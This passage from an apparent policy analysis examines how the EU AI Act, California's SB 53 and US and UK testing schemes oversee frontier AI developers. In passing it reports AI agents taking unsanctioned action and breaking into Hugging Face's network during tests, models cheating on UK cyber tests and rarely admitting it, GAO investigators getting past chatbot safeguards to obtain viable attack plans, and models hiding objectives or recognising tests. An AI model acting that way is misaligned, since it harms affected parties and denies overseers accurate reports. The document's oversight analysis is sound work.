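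Faster detection is possible. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that when agents took unsanctioned action during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in late July, the institute's security team spotted unusual traffic leaving the network and contained the incident within about an hour. One case is weak evidence, and the institute was watching its own tests, but it suggests that a rule on how developers monitor running agents would improve visibility more than a shorter reporting deadline would.

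### Do the reporting rules cover a model still in testing?

The AI Act mostly concerns models on the EU market, and some lawyers argue that it does not cover a model still being tested. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico read it more broadly, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

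This result is sensible but awkward to apply. A developer has to work out whether the effects reached Europe before it knows whether it must report to the Commission, and in the first days it may have little idea. A company that wanted to say nothing could use that uncertainty to justify its silence. Punto Informatico expects that the interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the developers.

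California's report form asks about internal use, so the same difficulty does not arise there, but the state's definition of an incident is a much greater obstacle. A break-in at a company's servers will ordinarily injure nobody and cost far less than the $1 billion that SB 53 requires for a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion would then be reportable, if at all, only as deception of the developer, and only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Although the intrusion was one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it did not have to report it to California.

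### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator about problems that never become incidents, such as a skipped test or a result that the developer described too favorably. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's frontier-AI rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

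Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and brief officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any director accused in the report. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

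The main weakness is the narrow group of people protected. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster may be the first to see an agent contacting outside servers, but falls outside that group because assessing safety risks isn't part of the job. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting what they reasonably believed was a breach of law. It offers less protection to someone who has seen something dangerous that no rule forbids, which is likely in a field with few binding rules.

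The AI Office's Whistleblower Tool is open to more people. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) lists engineers, contractors and compliance staff among its intended users. They can write in any EU language through a secure inbox, then follow the case and answer the Office's questions anonymously. This makes the tool more useful than a one-way tip line, since a first message rarely contains everything an investigator needs.

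Article 87 of the AI Act also bars retaliation, by applying the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements. But the directive takes effect through the laws of member states, so someone employed in San Francisco would probably have to rely on Californian law for protection against dismissal. That makes anonymity the more useful protection for staff of American developers.

### Complaints from customers and the public

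Companies that build products on another firm's model may complain under Article 89(2) that the developer has breached Articles 53 to 55, for example by withholding technical information it owes them or failing to report a serious incident. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and, where possible, attach evidence. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but complainants must identify themselves to it.

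Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), if the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, it must hear the complainant before deciding to close the case. Some firms will still hesitate to complain. A small company whose only product runs on one supplier's model has a lot to lose, and in a narrow market the details of a complaint could reveal who made it.

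The AI Office also has a Complaint Tool for the general public, which covers AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot offered by the company that built the underlying model. According to Help Net Security, the tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The table compares these channels with the Californian ones.

| Channel | Who may use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
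| California, developer's internal channel (large developers) | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or breach of SB 53 | Yes |
| California, Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | SB 53 does not specify |
| EU Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional link to a developer | Suspected breaches concerning models or AI systems | Yes |
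| EU downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| EU Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |

Under the European rules for frontier models, a victim that neither works for the developer nor builds on its model has no dedicated channel for reporting a suspected breach, even though it may learn of an incident first. In the July case, Hugging Face knew of the intrusion before OpenAI understood its own part in it. Such a victim can still write to the Office, but the Office does not have to respond. California's channel accepts incident reports from anyone, but the state has to review only those from developers.

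### What a request for information must contain

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation it has to keep, or for anything else needed to assess whether it complies with the act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must:

- state its legal basis and purpose;
- specify the information required;
- set a deadline;
- mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

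The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting information. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request if it needs information for its work. Lawyers may answer on a developer's behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for their answers.

A developer that ignores a request, or gives a false or incomplete answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may also evaluate the model itself if the information it receives is inadequate.

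The European Commission's AI Office has held technical "compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these its "first tool of choice", with formal powers available where dialogue falls short. Dialogue is quicker, and engineers may speak more freely when they don't risk a fine for what they say, but a developer can also give vague answers with little consequence.

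*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission has also reserved a right to interview company staff during investigations, and that 38 people were joining the AI Office to monitor companies. Mondaq places the interview power in Article 75a, which concerns certain AI systems, including those built by the same company as the underlying model. The Commission may therefore be able to use it when investigating a developer's chatbot, but not a model that the developer has never released, for which it would have to rely on written questions.

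### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission's first requests dealt with two subjects. Questions on security went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), summarising an interview that Virkkunen gave to Euractiv, reports that the Commission asked about:

- cybersecurity and the physical protection of infrastructure;
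- measures to stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model;
- the access that outside evaluators receive, and what the developer does with their safety recommendations;
- how the developer monitors use of the model after release.

The other questions concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the Commission sent them to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office. The Commission wanted the missing summaries and an account of how each company complies with copyright law, so that rights holders could find out whether a developer had used their work.

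Accounts differ on what the figure of 30 covers. Nemko Digital and Mondaq apply it to the copyright questions, while *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an Agence France-Presse story in The Star, applies it to the whole exercise. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, says that requests went to providers of general-purpose models and that those with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. If so, the two sets may have overlapped more than Mondaq and Nemko Digital suggest.

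Sources also disagree on when the first requests were sent. Mätzler and Wright both give 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. Borak (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, quoted a Commission spokesman on the 26th as saying that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests, which rules out the 29th. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend. The Commission's public confirmation, which The Star dates to 1 September, does not establish when the first requests were sent, so the only sources for 24 August are two lawyers, one of whom works for recipients.

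It is less clear whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. It must answer only if the request is made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75. Article 91, which governs models, provides for only one kind of request, and the developer "shall supply" the information. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen had also said that requests "will become mandatory" in August, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe.

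As the law is written, the August requests were binding if the Commission made them under Article 91, whatever they were called. A company that did not reply could still argue that the word "simple" had misled it, and a court might have some sympathy. A court may never have to decide this, because Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers.

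### The questions of 6 November

The August questions were mostly about safeguards. On Friday 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which ones had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. According to Uuk, who summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur, the Commission also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

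These are basic questions to ask fourteen weeks after officials announced that both companies had briefed them. Each incident report describes one event, so even a regulator that has received many may not know whether it has seen most of the cases or only a few. The Commission could have asked for a total sooner. It had the power to do so from 2 August, and an official had already raised the possibility of following up "more formally".

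Punto Informatico overstates the requests to the two companies by calling them an investigation. The implementing act lets the Commission use its information powers before it opens proceedings, and in November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step.

An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, makes a more basic criticism, which Uuk also summarises. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures on computation and test results. The threat of a fine discourages lying if someone could catch the lie, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes. For example, if OpenAI had received an information request on 17 July asking whether its agents had attacked anyone,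 it could have wrongly answered no in good faith.

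## The standards developers are checked against

A regulator that receives a truthful answer still has to decide whether the answer reveals a breach. In August 2026, the Commission asked developers how they prevent the theft of their models. One of them might have replied that fifty employees can copy the weights, which would show a breach if the rule limited access to ten people. But Article 55 of the AI Act requires only an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, so the Commission would first have to establish what counts as adequate.

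### Four kinds of requirement

A *principle*, such as Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, states an aim and leaves the means to the developer. To prove a breach, a regulator would have to show that the developer did less than it reasonably should have, which takes expert evidence, comparisons with other companies and an argument about how much risk is too much. An accident alone would not prove a breach, because accidents can happen even when a developer has taken reasonable care.

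A *process rule* requires the developer to take a particular step, such as assessing a model's risks before releasing it. Dates and documents can prove a breach, even to someone who doesn't understand the model. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety framework, and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The review also found that some evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. A weak test completed on time would have met the deadline, so compliance with a process rule can be poor evidence of safety.

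A *performance threshold* forbids the release of a model with a certain capability unless certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Such models need the company's "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and stronger security for the weights. A regulator would have to prove that the protections were missing and that the model had the capability, which is usually harder to prove. Anthropic (2026) explains in its post announcing the policy that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. It therefore can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies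 take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A *technical specification* prescribes the exact measures a developer must take. For example, Anthropic's security plans from 2024 would have allowed staff only temporary access to model weights, after they had used a hardware authentication device, given a reason and obtained another employee's approval. The company described these plans as non-binding. If a regulator made them mandatory, a single log entry showing access without approval would prove a violation. But a thief may find a route that the specification doesn't cover.

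### When a principle should become a rule

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses a spectrum from principles to specific rules, which is a coarser division than the four kinds above. In its driving example, a speed camera can enforce a limit of 70 miles per hour, but someone has to judge each case under a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed".

Schuett and colleagues would make a requirement more specific when regulators understand the risk and know what behaviour reduces it. A need for legal certainty is usually another reason to be specific. The effect of companies' incentives is harder to assess. A developer that gains by cutting corners may interpret a principle to suit itself, but it may also look for loopholes in a rule, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. They leave open which danger is greater for frontier AI.

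They also ask who should write the details, and prefer whoever has the expertise, can update the requirement quickly and has incentives close to the public's. After applying these questions to nine safety practices on a UK government list, they conclude that most requirements should stay abstract for now. They consider testing for dangerous capabilities "more art than science", and think developers know best how to draw out their own models' abilities. Reporting is an exception. Precise rules make sense there because governments already know roughly what information they need, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold it.

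Requirements can become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules for power plants. The rules were burdensome and still failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and from the 1990s the regulators moved towards principles.

Schuett and colleagues expect frontier AI to go the other way, from principles towards rules, as best practices emerge. Their advice to start with principles assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's safety measures than at writing detailed rules. That assumption seems right for a well-staffed regulator. One without the staff to judge would in practice let the developer decide what the principle means, which is why the paper pairs principles with close oversight and an urgent increase in regulators' capacity. Some matters may already be ready for rules. After the incidents of July 2026, a requirement to monitor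 outgoing network traffic while testing AI agents would address a known risk and be easy to check.

### Europe's articles and its Code of Practice

The AI Act largely follows this pattern, with detailed duties on information and broad ones on risk. Article 53 requires documentation, which an official can check against the act's list of contents, and a training summary, which can be checked against the AI Office's template. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Except for incident reporting, compliance with these duties is hard to judge without more detail.

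The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security concerns Article 55. Many of its commitments are process rules. Under Commitment 8, for example, a developer must assign responsibility for checking that its risk management works, and the results must reach its board. The Code leaves the developer to decide who does this checking and how, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. An official could easily establish that the board never received a report, but would find it harder to show that a report was too shallow.

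The Code also requires signatories to write a safety framework, define levels of risk in it and decide in advance which levels are acceptable. It therefore requires performance thresholds but lets each company set its own. The AI Office receives the framework and its updates without redactions.

Signing gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has indicated it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. But a signatory can still breach the act. Only a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption that a company following it complies.

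The six signatories named earlier, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta signed none of it. The act lets such companies use "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the differences, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Meta will therefore probably still have to explain its safety measures in terms of the Code.

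### Frameworks as law in the American states

California, New York and Illinois rely much more on the developer's own document. SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a framework covering ten subjects, and to comply with it. An attorney general can then check whether the framework omits a subject and whether the company followed it. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can pass both checks with a weak framework.

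How easily an attorney general can prove a breach depends on how precisely the company worded its framework. A late evaluation breaches a promise to evaluate every three months, but if the framework promises evaluations "as appropriate", the state would need experts to argue about what was appropriate. The law therefore gives a careful developer a reason to be vague, because a state could sue over the breach of any precise promise. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" will reduce this problem, but how much depends on the level of detail its regulator insists on.

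A developer can also change what it promised. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy shows how much a company can alter at once. California does not enforce this policy, because Anthropic addresses state laws through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. But SB 53 would not prevent a developer from making most of the same changes to the framework the law requires.

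### What Anthropic changed, and why

Earlier versions of the policy called for stricter safeguards as models became more capable, and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't implement them. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table draws on the policy and on a comparison by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. RAND, a research organisation, devised the security level in the table.

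| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if Anthropic could not keep risk acceptable, with an exception if rivals lacked equivalent safeguards | For highly capable models, delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
| Security against theft by states (RAND Security Level 4) | Commitment at higher capability levels | Recommendation for the industry |
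| Automated AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Work on published goals, once AI could compress two years of progress into one |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Still in force |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular series | Every three to six months |

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

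Anthropic adds that its thresholds proved ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model approached one. The political climate in the United States had also turned against regulation, and some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic writes that defining the later levels loosely enough to make compliance easy would have undermined the policy's purpose.

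Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as do Schuett and Anderljung, were at first rather negative about the change and became more positive. They agree that the collective problem is real and prefer an honest policy to promises that a company won't keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adding anything, and note that the new reports still rely largely on the company's assessment of itself.

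On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's research threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a more distant one. This shows that a company can change a threshold as it gets close to it, without a regulator's agreement. The change isn't evidence of bad faith. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and had already promised similar reports for more capable models.

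If the old policy had been a statutory framework, releasing a model without the safeguards required at its threshold would have given an attorney general a strong case against Anthropic. Under Version 3.0, the company could in some circumstances release the same model and explain its decision in a risk report. It would not be breaking its own rules, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

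### Speed and its limits

Defenders of self-written standards argue that a company can correct its rules much faster than a legislature can. Anthropic's record supports this argument. The company issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. By contrast, the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, does not take effect until January 2027.

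Some of the faster changes were improvements. In April 2026, after readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic clarified what it meant by doubling the pace of AI progress. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes dangerous help with new biological weapons more concretely than Version 3.0 did. The test is now whether a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need.

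A company can loosen its rules just as quickly. After finding that its evaluations had been three days late in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between them from three months to six. It plausibly argued that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. But when the company that broke a rule also rewrites it, outsiders have little way of telling whether the change is justified.

The statutes limit this freedom in a few ways. A framework must keep covering the required subjects, and the state's definition of catastrophic risk applies even if the company prefers another. Anthropic could remove radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy, but a California framework that ignored them would omit part of what the law covers. A developer that makes a material change must publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change. SB 53 also prohibits materially false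 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition can also apply to claims in a company's voluntary policy.

These limits would catch a secret change or a dishonest explanation, but they would not stop a developer from openly lowering its safeguards. Because a developer has 30 days to publish a change, it could apparently loosen its framework, release a model and explain the change several weeks later. Requiring publication before a looser rule takes effect would prevent this with little added burden. Anthropic already promises to publish policy changes no later than the day they take effect.

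Europe has a stronger safeguard, at least in law. A signatory to the Code can revise its framework, but Article 55 still requires it to mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission can decide that the new version is inadequate. To use that power, the Commission would have to prove that the signatory breached a principle, which is difficult.

### Formal standards

Standards bodies could provide a common measure that no developer can change alone. The state laws provide for this. For example, one of the ten subjects in a Californian framework is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. However, little of either exists yet for frontier models.

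The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, in 2023. NIST, the US federal standards agency, issued its AI Risk Management Framework the same year and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. These documents are voluntary and help organisations manage AI risks in general, but they don't specify which capabilities should prevent a model's release. NIST has also drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful foundation models, and published a second draft in January 2025. A 2023 executive order had required NIST to create guidance and benchmarks for testing AI capabilities, but President Trump revoked it that month.

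The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on harmonised standards, including one on risk management. They have concentrated on what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The act sets separate obligations for these systems and for general-purpose models. It allows developers of systemic-risk models to rely on the Code until a harmonised standard for their duties is published, so the Code remains the main source of detail.

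Schuett and colleagues warned that formal standards can be slow to update when many parties must agree, and that industry may dominate the committees. They advised standards bodies to keep most frontier AI requirements abstract for the time being. A detailed standard on dangerous capabilities might have been out of date soon after publication. Anthropic would ultimately like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until governments arrange this, Anthropic suggests that standards organisations and auditors could review the arguments voluntarily.

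## Checking claims by testing models

A standard for dangerous capabilities is useful only if someone can find out whether a model has them. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that can break into a company's network unaided, then tests its newest model and reports that the model can't do this. To check this claim, an oversight body can arrange its own evaluation of the model. It has to decide what access to ask for, what to test and how much the result proves.

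### From the claim to the result

The access testers need depends on how the claim is worded. "The model cannot break into a network" is a claim about capability. To check it, testers need a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could do if it complied. "Customers cannot use the model to break into a network" can be true even of a very capable model, as long as its safeguards hold. Testers can check this claim with the same access a customer has.

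| Access | What testers do with it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Use the product as a customer would | Whether the safeguards hold |
| A version without safeguards | Set dangerous tasks in a controlled setting | What the model can do |
| Internal records | Read the developer's test logs and monitoring data | Whether the developer tested as it reported |
| The model's internals | Measure and alter activity inside the neural network | Some signs of behaviour that outputs don't reveal |

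On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published the results of Zero Energy, the hardest cyberattack test it had designed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated network for a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. It tested the models without the safeguards that usually stop them from helping with attacks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, with no human help.

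The result is good evidence that these models can carry out a complete attack on a network of this kind. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models did original security research that it had not seen from a model before. That is a reasonable reading of what the models can do, but the danger to a real company is harder to judge because the simulated company had no human defenders and the public versions of the models have safeguards.

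A success also proves a capability only if the model did the task the testers intended. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same institute looked for cheating in its cyber tests and found it in all five models it examined. Few of them admitted it when questioned. A model that finds the answers in a badly protected file hasn't shown that it can break into the network, so testers have to read the record of what it did as well as the score.

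### Why failure proves less

A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Anthropic made this kind of mistake in some of its 2024 evaluations, where it did not ask the model to reason step by step.

Testers also have to allow for chance. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails n times in a row is

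(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a hundred straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as about 3 percent. Much lower rates can matter to an attacker who can run the model many times. At one success per thousand attempts, someone who tried a thousand times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 3,000 straight failures to rule out that rate, and the result would apply only to their own instructions and tools. Someone with better instructions might get a higher rate from the same model.

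A model's failure on a test is more informative when the task is easy. While models still failed quick biology tests, their developers had a fairly good reason to think they couldn't help much with the harder work of making a biological weapon. Anthropic could no longer make that argument once its models began to pass.

### Four covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested safeguards in spring 2026 with no more access than a customer has. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used platforms (Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT), then randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. The developers did not know about the tests, according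 to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

All four platforms refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and consultations with experts, and GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable. GAO released its report on 18 November but withheld the prompts and didn't identify which platform produced which plan.

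Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed. The objection matters for ranking the platforms or estimating how often their safeguards fail. But a single bypass would disprove a claim that determined users can't get around the safeguards, and GAO found one on every platform.

The tests are weaker evidence of how much the platforms contributed. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where details in the plans came from. To measure the platforms' contribution, GAO would have needed a comparison group working on the same plans with only a search engine, but it ran only four tests, one for each platform.

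### Europe's power to evaluate models

GAO needed no special permission because it tested products that anyone can use. For deeper access, an oversight body needs either a legal right or the developer's consent. In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office a legal right. The Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer complies. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. In either case, it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

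The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It may request access through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give reasons and a deadline. A developer that refuses risks the same fine as one that ignores a request for information.

The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover a version without safeguards, and perhaps the model's weights, but the article mentions neither, so a developer could dispute a demand for weights. Because the act may not cover a model still in testing, the Commission's right to test is clearest after customers have the model. In November the Commission was still only gathering information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that Article 92 may go unused for a while.

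### Executive Order 14409

The United States and the United Kingdom test models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Under the American order of June 2026, a developer can ask the government during a model's development whether it is a "covered frontier model" and so qualifies for the review of up to 30 days. The order makes the government's access subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It provides for officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to publish the assessments.

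The classified benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking could fall outside the scheme. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as saying that the framework is meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability, though the order does not include that condition. Sacks also welcomed the cut in the review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, because developers could run the review alongside other preparations for release. Thirty days may be enough to run existing tests. But the UK institute took five months to build Zero Energy, so American testers who discovered an unexpected ability would have little time to design a new test for it.

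The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to similar gaps. The review will miss risks if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the period is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

The agencies' deadline for finishing the framework was 1 August. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House previewed it that month to selected technology companies, but generally not to smaller or open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House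 to publish it. The group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages through a records request and lawsuit, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered.

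Keeping the test questions secret matters because a model's score is meaningful only if the questions are new to it. In October, Scale AI, which builds tests for models, published DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with CAISSI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department. The test has 600 expert-curated questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, explains that models learn widely distributed tests. He is right, though Scale sells such tests and has an interest in saying so.

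That reason doesn't apply to the threshold for review or the number of models the government has tested. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the review with export controls on encryption, for which officials published the key length that triggered the controls but kept their assessment methods classified. She proposes publishing the capabilities that make a model "covered", annual statistics on reviews and a notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. None of this would help a developer prepare its model for the test questions.

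De Mooy also criticises the order for leaving unclear what happens when the 30 days run out. On 26 June, before the framework was finished, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank, which is very critical of President Trump, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, particularly because the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. A developer might well agree to testing because it fears a restriction. That could give the government access to more models, but outsiders would still be unable to judge the tests.

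De Mooy also mentions reports that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that it could lead officials to alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes.

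The UK AI Security Institute likewise depends on developers for early access, but it does publish results. Zero Energy's results give other governments and companies some idea of what the models can do and under what conditions. The institute's access could also depend on the US government. Conner notes that the American framework may restrict developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

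### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

Even a well-run and fully published test shows only what a model does while someone is testing it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, Lexsi Labs, May 2026) argues that such tests therefore cannot support some of the most important safety claims. In the paper, "behavioural assurance" means evidence from a model's outputs, including evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

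They assume that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't begin to escape control and has limited capacity to cause a catastrophe. But a model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same record as one without it, so a clean record can't establish that the objective is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu overstate what the laws demand, since neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires proof that a model has no hidden objectives. They accept that a company can comply through its own paperwork, and say they are asking what an outsider could verify. On that reading, the problem is that people may take compliance as proof of safety. Their account of the law also needs some caution, because they checked only four of the 21 laws and other documents in their inventory against the original text. They write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in California's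 vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 has civil penalties of its own.

Their central argument holds for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. For one that sometimes slips, a clean test is some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let h be the initial probability that the model has a hidden objective, and c the probability that the test would expose it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

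h(1 − c) / (1 − hc)

Suppose h is 10 percent. A test that exposes half of such models would reduce it to about 5 percent, while one that exposes a twentieth of them would reduce it to about 9.5 percent. Nobody knows c for a new frontier model. It is probably lower when models can recognise tests, as some have done in published experiments. It may also fall as models become harder to monitor, a subject the Commission raised with OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

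The argument doesn't undermine claims that a capability exists, as Seth and Sankarapu agree, and tests can also support narrow claims about bias or robustness. Tests can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but repeated failure at easy tasks, despite serious efforts to draw the ability out, makes this more likely. The argument most weakens claims that a model has no hidden objectives or never deceives.

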